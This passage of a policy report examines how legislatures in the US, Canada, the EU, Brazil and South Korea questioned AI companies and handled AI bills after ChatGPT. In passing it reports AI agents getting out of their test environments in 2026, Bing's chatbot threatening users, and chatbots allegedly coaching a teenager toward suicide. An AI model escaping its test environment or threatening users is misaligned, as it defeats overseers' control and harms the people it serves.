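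Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs the chips used to train most large models, was much more sceptical. He accepted that some high-risk uses of AI might need licences, but called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction, not reality", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). His confidence has looked less justified since AI agents began getting out of their test environments in 2026.

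He also said that no country or company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development. Altman had told the subcommittee nearly the opposite in May, saying that the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive processors gave the United States a way to set international standards. Amodei had also called chips a bottleneck. Nvidia had a commercial reason to play down chokepoints, since a government that believed in them would be more likely to restrict sales. All three opinions on the senators' most practical means of control came from people whose companies bought or sold the chips.

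Blumenthal hoped to have a law by the end of 2023. A year later he was still calling the plan a draft.

### What former employees said

The witnesses at the last hearing in the series were people who had left AI companies, rather than executives. Hawley said that the executives always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they told the subcommittee.

Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified that outsiders tended to dismiss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person, as marketing or science fiction, while many people inside the companies took it entirely seriously. Some insiders thought it was one to three years away. Companies said the science was too young for regulation. Toner said nobody could yet tell when the systems would become dangerous, and that in the meantime decisions were being driven by profit and competition.

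Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, gave the most specific evidence in the series. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in its security would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous abilities but had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor". According to Saunders, the team responsible for controlling future, more capable systems no longer existed, and its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources. His statements appear in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), on the news site Tech Policy Press.

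Saunders had resigned from OpenAI because he distrusted the company, which had no witness on the panel to answer him, and his estimate that AGI could arrive in as little as three years was a forecast. But his account of the security weaknesses concerned systems he had used himself. Altman had told the same subcommittee in 2023 that OpenAI built safety into its systems "at all levels". Senators could not have found the weaknesses by questioning Altman harder, because they would have needed to know about them first. Saunders asked Congress for a clear place for employees to report problems and legal protection for those who did.

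### The closed forums

The Senate held the first of its AI Insight Forums on 13 September 2023, the day after Microsoft and Nvidia testified, as Miller (2023) noted in *Transcript*. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, ran the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. By early December they had held nine, on subjects including jobs, elections, copyright, national security and the gravest risks of AI. More than 150 people took part. The first forum brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, along with union and civil rights leaders. Reporters could not attend. Schumer said afterwards that everyone present raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI.

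There was a reasonable case for holding closed forums. In the first public hearing, Kennedy had asked witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might therefore regulate it badly. A forum could teach dozens of senators at once, including those whose committees did not deal with technology. Guests who disagreed could debate one another for hours instead of giving short, timed answers. Companies might also admit weaknesses in private that they would not mention on camera.

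Hawley refused to attend, and objected to inviting what he called the biggest monopolists in the world to advise Congress while keeping the public out. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that senators could not question the guests aloud. The organisers published participants' written statements, but a company's lawyers can prepare those. There is no transcript of the discussion, so outsiders cannot compare what an executive said there with what the company did next.

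A year later, Blumenthal recalled that Altman had sat in his office, described an earlier version of the technology and assured him that there would be safeguards. Blumenthal now believed that companies were cutting corners. The public can read Altman's letter to Kennedy word for word, but it has only Blumenthal's memory of this conversation.

The evidence that closed forums encouraged candour is also weaker than it sounds. No admission of a serious safety failure made in the forums has become public. The frankest account of such a failure in this period came from Saunders, who testified under oath at a public hearing. The forums were probably better for teaching than for oversight, because closed discussions and guests chosen by the hosts are less of a problem when the aim is to learn how a technology works.

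The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They called for federal spending on AI outside defence to reach at least $32 billion a year. On regulation, they mostly asked existing committees to consider questions such as how to handle high-risk uses and whether to require testing before release. They did not adopt the proposal for a licensing agency, which Altman, Smith, Blumenthal and Hawley had all publicly supported.

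### The House task force

In February 2024, leaders of the House of Representatives appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to an AI task force led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had studied computer science. The task force consulted more than 100 experts and published its report that December, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations.

The task force wanted Congress to proceed in small steps and rely on existing regulators, much as the British government had proposed. Its report covered many more subjects than the Senate hearings, including farming, health care, energy and the government's own use of AI. Because members of both parties had to agree on the text, the report was useful for judging what might pass but of little use for learning what any company had done. It came out weeks before a new Congress took office.

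### From risk to competition

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where he appeared alongside Smith and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that they urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Altman warned against badly designed rules that would slow American companies down. Fortune (2025) described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential".

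Senators' questions had changed as much as the answers they received. Ted Cruz asked how close China was to catching up. John Curtis presented his state as a good place to build AI infrastructure, according to his office's *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*, but he also asked how to protect households from rising energy costs. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy commentator quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, wrote that the discussion had shifted from reining AI in to building it out, and that Altman had reversed his position on licensing.

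Altman had reasons besides self-interest to change his mind about licensing. Chinese companies had become stronger competitors, and people can lose faith in an idea after two years of seeing how governments handle it. But he had told senators in 2023 that licensing was for future, more capable models, and he no longer wanted it in 2025, when the models were more capable.

Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, was one of the few senators to ask about OpenAI's conduct, including its plans to reorganise and whether it would honour its founding charter. She began by saying, "Five minutes will not suffice for me," and promised to send written questions (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing*, 2025).

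### Chatbots and children

Congress remained worried about AI in 2025, but its concern increasingly centred on children. In August, after Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors, Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg demanding documents. On 16 September he chaired a hearing of a different Judiciary subcommittee, and the main witnesses were parents.

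Matthew Raine testified about his son Adam, who had died by suicide that April at the age of 16. Raine said that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework help and that it ended up coaching him towards his death. Megan Garcia described the death of her 14-year-old son after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Both families had sued, and OpenAI has denied responsibility in the Raine case. Because the parents had read their children's conversations, they could tell senators what the chatbots had said, in more detail than executives had ever been asked to give.

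Two years earlier, in 2023, Durbin had asked Altman in writing how to protect children's mental health. Altman replied that OpenAI trained its systems to refuse to produce suicidal or self-harm content, required parental consent for users aged 13 to 18, and wanted its services to be "useful, not addictive". He did not say in his answer how often the systems failed to refuse, or whether they would keep refusing over months of conversation.

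On the morning of the parents' hearing, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages and would apply stricter rules to teenagers. The timing suggests that the hearing played a part, though the company was already facing the Raine lawsuit. In November a House subcommittee questioned two psychiatrists and a privacy researcher on the same subject, but no one from an AI company.

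## What did committees achieve when they had an AI bill before them?

A minister who wants a law needs the cooperation of the committee examining it, which gives members bargaining power that the British and Australian inquiries lacked. Committees in Canada, the European Union, Brazil and South Korea worked on AI bills after ChatGPT came out. The bills gave them influence over governments and the wording of the law, but much less over AI companies. Canada is the most useful case because its parliament had an AI bill and then lost it.

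### A bill older than ChatGPT

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022, more than five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It combined two privacy acts with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Attard-Frost (2025) explains in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* that companies that developed, supplied or ran "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce risks, keep records and disclose key information. The bill did not define a high-impact system, because the government planned to do that later by regulation.

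MPs were still debating the bill in April 2023. In *House of Commons Hansard #181 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, on openparliament.ca, the Conservative Michelle Rempel Garner compared the bill to rules for scribes and calligraphers written just as the printing press arrived. She said ChatGPT had "arguably rendered the approach this bill proposes obsolete". René Villemure of the Bloc Québécois asked whether the bill was still as valid as it had been before generative AI. Another Conservative, Stephanie Kusie, replied that something had to be done about AI but that the bill needed a lot of work.

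Rempel Garner wanted the government to drop the AI part of the bill and start again in public. She objected that regulators would write the important rules in private and take years to finish them. She also warned that rigid definitions would soon be out of date, which is in some tension with her objection, since leaving details to regulation is the usual way to avoid that problem. She told the House that AI had come up only a few times in Parliament, and that she and Senator Colin Deacon were starting an all-party working group to learn about it.

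Four days later the House voted by wide margins to send the bill to its industry committee. The committee did not meet on it until 26 September, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022).

### Getting the amendments out of the minister

At that first meeting François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, described the changes the government would make to the bill but did not supply their wording. Witnesses were therefore about to testify on a text the government already intended to change.

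Two days later the Conservative Brad Vis moved that the committee order Champagne and the department to hand over the amendments. The privacy commissioner had come to testify that afternoon, but after his opening statement the members argued about the motion until they adjourned. The votes were close, according to the industry committee's minutes in the Canadian House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting* (2023). The governing Liberals had no majority in the House or on the committee. The Liberal Ryan Turnbull tried to replace the deadline of five business days with "when they are available", but the opposition restored the deadline and passed the order by six votes to five. Members dropped a demand for the department's briefing notes, and a Conservative proposal to pause the study failed because the Bloc member sided with the Liberals.

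The committee had ordered the text of the amendments. On 3 October Champagne sent an overview with some detail of the proposed changes, explaining that officials were still drafting the text with the Department of Justice.

The Conservative Rick Perkins responded on 17 October with a much harsher motion. It called for summoning the department's top civil servant, obtaining the speaking notes officials had prepared for Champagne, and stopping all meetings on the bill until the committee got what it wanted. It also proposed asking the House for the power to order the minister to appear, which suggests that the committee, like those in Britain, lacked that power. Members removed nearly all of this, then voted 11 to none to order the draft privacy amendments by 20 October, according to the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting* minutes. The order still included the statement that members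 were "deeply concerned about the contradictions" in the minister's evidence.

The committee agreed to wait for the AI amendments until it began its hearings on AI, according to the minister's covering letter from the innovation department (ISED, 2023). Members received the full text on 28 November, nine weeks after Champagne first described the amendments, and by then they had held ten meetings on the bill. A witness told them that day that "in its current form, AIDA is unintelligible" and that, even with the minister's letter, there were no criteria for deciding how the government would regulate AI, although fines could reach C$10 million or 3 per cent of a company's gross revenue (House of Commons, 2023).

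### What the amendments would have required

The new text answered many of the complaints about vagueness. It listed seven kinds of use that would count as high-impact:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about who gets a service and at what price
- identifying people, or judging their behaviour or state of mind, from biometric data
- moderating and ranking content online
- health care and emergency services
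- decisions by courts and tribunals
- police work

It also added duties for general-purpose systems, which the original bill had not singled out. Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, test its safeguards, and have an outside party check its compliance. The company would also have had to make its "best efforts" to ensure that people could recognise the system's output as AI-generated, unaided or with free software. The department chose that weaker standard because watermarking, which hides a recognisable pattern in AI output, was still unreliable.

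The most important changes for oversight concerned the AI and Data Commissioner, who would have enforced the act. The original bill gave investigative powers to the minister, whose department also promoted the AI industry. The amendments moved these powers to the commissioner, who could have entered companies' premises, copied data and tested their systems. The commissioner would also have published a report every year, giving Parliament regular information from an official who could inspect companies.

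Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that AI regulation should begin with rules of this kind, which help people find and study risks. They write that companies choose what to disclose, so a government that waits for strong evidence before acting may never get it. Their example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023. It threatened users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Rempel Garner had cited the same chatbot in her April speech as proof that the industry could not regulate itself.

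The Canadian amendments might not have covered that episode, since companies would have had to report only incidents involving serious harm or failed safeguards against it. The duties would not have applied to research and development before a product reached the market, so a company would probably not have had to tell anyone if a model misbehaved in the company's own tests. The commissioner would also have remained inside the innovation department.

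### What a list of meetings revealed

Champagne had told the committee that the government had held more than 300 meetings about the bill with academics, businesses and civil society. On 9 November 2023 members asked for details. Champagne (2023) replied within two weeks with a table of 314 meetings, hoping it would let the committee continue "without further delay". The phrase shows that the committee could get this kind of information so quickly because the minister wanted the bill to move and members could slow it down.

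Andrew Clement, a retired University of Toronto computer scientist, presented his analysis of the table when he testified in January 2024. He counted 223 meetings with businesses, including 36 with American technology giants, and nine with Canadian civil society groups, according to the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting* (2024). He called the minister's description of a wide consultation misleading. He also said that organisations of consumers, workers and other affected people were completely absent, which is a slight overstatement because the table includes four meetings with the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, which campaigns for consumers. Businesses accounted for about 70 per cent of the meetings.

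The first meeting in the table took place on 23 June 2022, a week after the government introduced the bill, so the table doesn't show that anyone outside government had a say in the original draft. Champagne attended only two of the 314 meetings, one with the government's AI advisory council and one with the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify. OpenAI appears once, on 15 May 2023, the day before Sam Altman testified to the US Senate.

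Other witnesses pointed out gaps in the bill. On 7 December 2023 one objected that a department whose job was to promote AI could not be trusted to regulate it, according to the House of Commons. In January Rempel Garner asked whether the bill would protect women from fake intimate images. Clement said it would not, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the same university, said it was not clear enough about monitoring AI systems' output. Attard-Frost counts 137 witnesses and 113 written submissions in all. Unions and artists' groups thought the bill did too little to protect workers and creators, and the Assembly of First Nations said a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted Indigenous peoples.

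### How the bill died

The committee began going through the bill clause by clause on 8 April 2024. According to the House of Commons, it had held ten such meetings and was still on clause 2 when members returned from the summer break on 19 September. Clause 2 was a large part of the bill, since it contained an entire privacy act, but AIDA was in clause 39 and the committee had to go through the clauses in between first.

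The main obstacle was not AI but a disagreement over a proposed tribunal that would hear appeals in privacy cases. On 23 September members debated a plan to study credit card practices for two weeks and return to the bill on 21 October. On 26 September they argued over Champagne's remarks to the newspaper La Presse, in which he blamed the opposition for more than a year of delays. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party said that the government side had been delaying too, and doubted that there was time to reach "the AI stuff" at all. Turnbull denied that anyone had filibustered. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology* shows that they settled the matter by having the chair write to the minister to urge more care in public statements about the committee.

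That was the committee's 34th and last meeting on the bill. On 6 January 2025 the government prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill. The committee had not voted on any of the AI amendments it had worked hard to obtain.

Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, blame a series of missed opportunities that delayed the act until it died. Attard-Frost blames weak consultation, vague drafting and amendments that came too late. Both explanations are plausible, but the sequence of meetings also suggests a simpler cause. The government had tied AI to a privacy reform that members found harder to settle, so the committee never reached the AI part. Clement and Rempel Garner had wanted the two parts separated.

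### The European Parliament rewrites the AI Act

The draft of the European Union's AI Act was even older than the Canadian bill. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published it in April 2021. The draft based its rules on how people used AI, with strict duties in areas such as hiring and policing, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament cannot introduce laws itself, but the Act needed its approval, so its committees could rewrite the draft and then negotiate it with national governments.

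The European Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees were still preparing their joint version of the bill when ChatGPT came out, and they added rules for what they called foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The full Parliament adopted this version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It would have required anyone releasing a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with help from independent experts. Developers of generative AI would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used in training.

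Negotiations with the governments took place in private. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December.

Parliament kept binding rules for models but gave up applying the full set to every developer. Under the final act, all developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. Only developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Members also had to accept exceptions to the ban they had wanted on live facial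 recognition by police in public places. Parliament approved the act on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46.

The narrower rules are defensible, since a small firm with a modest model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and expert reviews cost money. Their weakness is the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing power. The Commission can change the threshold, but either Parliament or the governments can block the change. The Canadian amendments would have let the cabinet revise the list of high-impact uses by regulation, after considering set criteria.

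Since the act became law in 2024, members from the two committees have followed its implementation through a joint working group, which meets largely in private and cannot order companies to hand over documents. Each member can also put up to 20 written questions to the Commission in any three months. The Commission is supposed to answer within six weeks, or three for priority questions. A British MP can submit 20 questions online in a single day. Members' questions go to the Commission, not the companies, so they depend on what its officials know and choose to disclose.

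Members have also tried to defend the text they negotiated, but with far less influence than they had before they voted for it. In March 2025 several who had worked on the act wrote to the Commission about a draft code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the rules for general-purpose models. They objected that the draft made it optional for companies to assess some risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code, published that July, names four risks that companies must always assess, including loss of control over AI and help with cyberattacks, but not harm to fundamental rights.

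### Brazil's bill passes one chamber

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 began in the Senate, where senators set up a temporary committee on AI that reviewed the competing proposals and developed alternatives until December 2024. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the bill follows the EU's approach of setting stricter rules for riskier uses and would create a new authority to enforce them. To win enough support, the bill's backers removed social media recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, about 19 months after the Senate's president introduced it.

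The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, created its own special committee in May 2025 and started hearings in June. Deputies heard experts on how to define and regulate AI, on fundamental rights and on the use of AI in public infrastructure. They also held a seminar for industry. The May 2026 edition of the Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker listed no vote by the Chamber.

Because there are two chambers, much of this repeated ground the Senate had covered, although deputies could also consider systems released since the Senate's vote. The delay is less of a threat to the bill than it was in Canada, since bills that come from the Senate do not lapse when the Chamber's term ends. More than 40 other AI bills were before the two houses, so deputies who disliked this one had many alternatives to promote.

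### South Korea merges 19 bills

In South Korea, a National Assembly subcommittee approved a combined AI bill in February 2023, but the bill expired when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Members of the new Assembly introduced their own versions, and the science and technology committee merged 19 bills into one. The merged bill was not very controversial. The Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 with 260 of the 264 members present in favour, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law.

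The law requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, and to take safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in the country. Unlike the EU's law, it bans no uses of AI outright. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), which is trivial for a frontier AI company.

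The Assembly left many details, including the computing threshold, to a government decree. Some members later proposed delaying the companies' duties for three years, but the law took effect on schedule in January 2026. Korean committees can question ministries about the law and call company executives as witnesses during the Assembly's audit of the government each autumn. They have little enforcement to examine for now, because the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

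### What a bill adds to a committee's powers

| Legislature | What the committee could do | Time | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Order documents and officials, amend the bill, or hold it up | Nearly 31 months, then the bill died | The government drafted major AI amendments, but the committee never reached them |
| European Parliament | Rewrite the draft and negotiate with governments | Nearly 35 months from proposal to Parliament's final vote | Members added rules for all foundation models, then narrowed the strictest ones |
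| Brazil | Rewrite the bill in each chamber | 19 months in the Senate, still in the Chamber in May 2026 | Senators removed social media algorithms from the high-risk list |
| South Korea | Choose between rival bills and merge them | 7 months from the start of the new Assembly | 19 bills became one law, with many details left to the government |

The slowest process produced the most detailed law, while the law that passed fastest left the most to officials, so speed is a poor measure of how well a committee has done. In the two fastest stages, in Korea and the Brazilian Senate, committees saved time by leaving questions to ministers or dropping provisions that would have lost the bill votes.

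Canadian standing committees can send for people and papers under Standing Order 108(1) whether or not they have a bill before them, and the order of September 2023 rested on that power. The bill gave the opposition leverage because the minister needed the committee to report it back to the House, and the opposition had the votes to delay that. A committee with a government majority would probably have accepted Turnbull's wording and received the amendments whenever the department was ready. The government's lack of a majority also let the dispute over the privacy tribunal drag on until the session ended.

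This bargaining power worked on the government, not on AI companies. The documents the Canadian committee ordered were the minister's drafts and his list of meetings. Companies came to give their opinions on the bill, much as in Britain. The European Parliament went further by writing disclosure duties into law, but companies owe most of that information to the Commission or the public, not to members of the Parliament.

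### Canada's committees without a bill

After AIDA died, Canadian committees returned to inquiries. On 17 September 2025 the ethics committee, which also covers privacy and access to information, agreed to study the challenges of AI and its regulation. In early 2026 it heard from AI Governance and Safety Canada and from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, appeared on 5 February, according to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026). The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that members asked about the national AI strategy and the direction of future rules.

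In 2023 members could compare the minister's statements with a draft law and demand the missing text. Without a bill, they went back to asking what the government intended to do. The study still has advantages, since members can pursue any part of the subject and a dispute over a privacy tribunal cannot delay them.

Other committees took up parts of the same subject. In April 2026 the heritage committee recommended clear, standardised labels on AI-generated content, CKOM reported. The government had proposed something similar in its 2023 amendments, which would have made companies try to ensure that people could recognise such content. The industry committee held its last meeting on AI in Canadian industry on 16 June 2026 and planned to report in the autumn, according to Giuliani (2026), a student volunteer with the campaign group Mines Action Canada. Its witnesses had also discussed autonomous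 weapons and public trust in AI.

In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota argue that the government should concentrate on coordinating its existing rules rather than pursue another broad bill. They note that AIDA spent nearly three years in Parliament without producing an enforceable rule. Coordination would be quicker, but existing rules may not give any official the right to inspect a general-purpose model, which the 2023 amendments would have granted.

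Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*, reported that by December 2026 so many committees were studying AI that MPs from different parties were interested in creating a permanent AI committee. Such a committee could build up expertise and spare witnesses from repeating themselves. It would have the same formal powers as the committee that obtained Champagne's amendments, but it would not have a bill that a minister needed it to pass.

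## Who gave legislators their information about AI?

Most committees that took up generative AI had little expertise of their own and learned from the witnesses they invited, many of whom worked for AI companies. Several legislatures also have research offices, which produced useful work but knew little about the companies beyond what the companies disclosed. A permanent committee, like the one some Canadian MPs wanted, can build its own expertise over years.

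### Who testified to Congress

Stanford HAI sorted everyone who testified at AI-related hearings in the US Congress into four groups.

| Group | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 19% | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Academia | 26% | 35% | 19% | 25% | 15% |
| Government | 35% | 17% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Other, including non-profit groups | 26% | 30% | 28% | 33% | 38% |

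Industry's share of congressional witnesses did not rise when ChatGPT came out, because Congress invited many more people of every kind. It jumped in 2025, when hearings turned towards competition with China. Officials' share fell the most over the whole period, which matters because they are the witnesses Congress can most easily hold to account. Stanford HAI suggests that companies appear more often because they now build most of the leading models, which makes them better sources of technical information but also gives them more reason to influence policy.

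Witnesses were also unevenly divided among subjects. From 2017 to 2025, House committees heard 49 witnesses on AI in national security and defence, and 20 on risks to users and their rights.

Leach looked more closely at a small part of this record, the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held between May 2023 and September 2024. Industry representatives made up ten of the sixteen witnesses counted in the paper's results, but its method section gives a total of 21.

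The appendix lists 21 people. Leach labels eight of them only as technology industry, and two more, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as both academia and technology industry. Those ten are a little under half of the 21, rather than nearly two-thirds. All ten were among the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings, so the smaller total may be a slight miscount from before Leach added the sixth hearing.

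Even a count of ten overstates the industry's presence, because it includes Marcus and Bengio, who came to warn senators about AI. Three of the other eight ran small companies that worked on synthetic voices or deepfake detection. Only five witnesses spoke for companies that build large models or supply the chips for them: OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Still, the eight industry witnesses were 38 per cent of the total, compared with Stanford's figure of 27 per cent for all AI hearings in those two years, so this series leaned towards industry.

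### Did senators adopt the industry's beliefs?

Leach was mainly interested in what witnesses and senators took for granted. After listing the witnesses, Leach marked passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, and grouped them into themes. Leach used ideas from Steven Lukes and Langdon Winner to choose the passages. Lukes, a political theorist, argued that powerful people can shape what others believe their own interests are. Winner, who wrote about the politics of technology, argued that choices about a new technology become hard to reverse once people have invested in it. Leach chose such early hearings for this reason.

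Leach found that industry witnesses voiced three beliefs that senators shared. They said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were defending the country's values against rivals, above all China. Leach calls the third belief AI nationalism.

The clearest case of a senator dropping a witness's caveat concerned cancer. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure it, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the subcommittee's next hearing, in July, its chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat.

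That example is weaker than it looks, because Blumenthal said in the same sentence that senators had not "really talked about them much", which suggests that they had spent most of their time on risks. Leach also quotes Dick Durbin, but Durbin spoke of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do, so he presented the benefits as possible, not certain. The most extravagant claim about benefits came from an academic, Stuart Russell, who put the value of AI roughly as capable as a person at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the US stock market. Russell did not explain the figure to senators, but he had set out a similar calculation in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where he estimated what it would be worth to raise everyone on Earth to a comfortable Western standard of living.

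The order of events is a bigger problem for the argument. To show that senators shared the industry's sense of inevitability, Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker said it in May 2023 and Dally in September. Similarly, Leach writes that senators took up the link between American values and AI development after industry witnesses had laid it out. The example is Chris Coons, who worried at the May hearing about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party. The two industry witnesses whom Leach quotes on rivalry between countries spoke later, Dally in September 2023 and Rijul Gupta of Deep Media in April 2024. (Leach places Dally's remark in the May hearing, but Nvidia did not testify there.)

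Senators could have got these ideas from industry before the hearings began. Leach mentions one likely route, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. In 2020 it recommended that the government pay for a national AI research infrastructure. Senators could equally have got the ideas from newspapers or worked them out on their own. Booker, for example, could have seen for himself that people all over the world were using ChatGPT.

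Senators' adoption of a belief doesn't prove that witnesses influenced them, and the study makes no comparison that would help to test this. Leach could have compared senators' remarks before and after they heard particular witnesses, or compared these hearings with others that had fewer company witnesses. One person chose and coded the passages, and the paper does not report how often each belief came up or how often senators challenged it. Leach is also openly critical of the industry, and the paper's title calls the shared beliefs "(Mis)Understandings". Leach assumes that AI models only copy patterns from existing work and that the technology will never live up to the promises. A reader who expects more of AI, a position that is easier to defend now than in 2023, could see some of the senators' optimism as a reasonable forecast.

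The paper's least fair claim is that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI down or limit its makers' power. Altman had asked for licences that a government agency could revoke, and Blumenthal wrote a plan for them. Blumenthal did say that a pause was not "going to happen", but he was making a prediction, which proved correct.

Others have read the same period very differently. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, describes the debate of 2023 as "far more fear-based" than the one two years later, and cites the first hearing in Leach's series as an example. Chamber of Progress, an industry group funded by technology companies, used an AI model to sort the topics in testimony from 28 AI hearings in 2023. Its *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) reports that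 Congress began with talk of a new federal agency and ended by favouring rules for particular uses of AI, a change the group plainly welcomed. IBM had recommended almost exactly that approach in May.

Only three of Leach's hearings took place in 2023, so they are a small part of that year's record. If companies did change senators' minds, the move away from a licensing agency is better evidence of it than a shared genie metaphor.

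### Witnesses elsewhere

The figures for other legislatures are mostly totals. The Commons science committee heard 33 witnesses on AI, the Lords communications committee 41, and the Canadian industry committee 137 on a bill that also covered privacy. These totals don't separate company witnesses from the rest, and they are little help in judging whose evidence a committee relied on. The Lords committee warned about regulatory capture, yet cited companies' submissions when it argued for a policy that would suit those companies.

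Written submissions usually come from a wider range of people than hearing testimony does, because anyone can write in but the committee chooses whom to hear. The Australian Parliament's *Appendix 1* lists those who wrote to the Senate's 2024 inquiry. In one run of 22 submissions, Google was the only large AI developer. The others included university research centres, the journalists' and actors' union, publishers, authors, a small business council, a human rights group and several individuals. The AI companies still got most of the attention, partly because senators had more to ask them.

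What a committee learns depends on how it arranges its witnesses as well as who they are. In its inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI, Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights gave part of one session to a single witness, Google's global head of human rights. Hearing a witness alone lets members concentrate on one company, but no other witness can object to an answer, as Marcus did when Altman avoided naming his worst fear.

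The organisers of the US Senate's closed forums also chose their guests. More than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Chuck Schumer asking to join a conversation they thought companies dominated, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). The first forum included the Writers Guild and the film industry's trade association, but none of these artists. Schumer replied that the group was balanced. For the second forum, *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists speakers including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the head of the payments company Stripe, but also the director of the American trade unions' technology institute.

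### Research offices

Legislators can also ask people who work for them. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which existed only to study new technology for its members. It opened in the early 1970s and published about 750 reports. It had around 140 staff and a budget of about $22 million when a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995. Critics said it was slow, since a full assessment could take two years, and that it duplicated other offices' work.

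Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 members of the House proposed $6 million to do so, and Senators Thom Tillis and Mazie Hirono backed a bill to modernise it, but neither effort succeeded. That year the National Academy of Public Administration, which had studied the question at Congress's request, advised members to strengthen the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service instead.

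The GAO had just set up a science and technology team, which has since grown to more than 100 people. It published a two-page introduction to generative AI in June 2023, followed by longer reports on commercial uses, on how developers train and test their models, and on effects on people and the environment. The GAO learned far more about government than about companies. In July 2025 it reported that 11 federal agencies had listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. Developers told it little about their training data beyond what they had already published, and it found that companies generally did not report how much energy and water generative AI consumed.

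The Congressional Research Service explains issues to members of Congress and sets out their options, but does not recommend any. It already had experience with AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts 243 of its reports from 2019–20 that were about AI or mentioned it. By the end of February 2023 it had published a paper on generative AI and copyright, and in May it published a guide to the privacy questions. When Marsha Blackburn asked Altman about songwriters that month, senators already had an independent summary of copyright law as it applied to generative AI.

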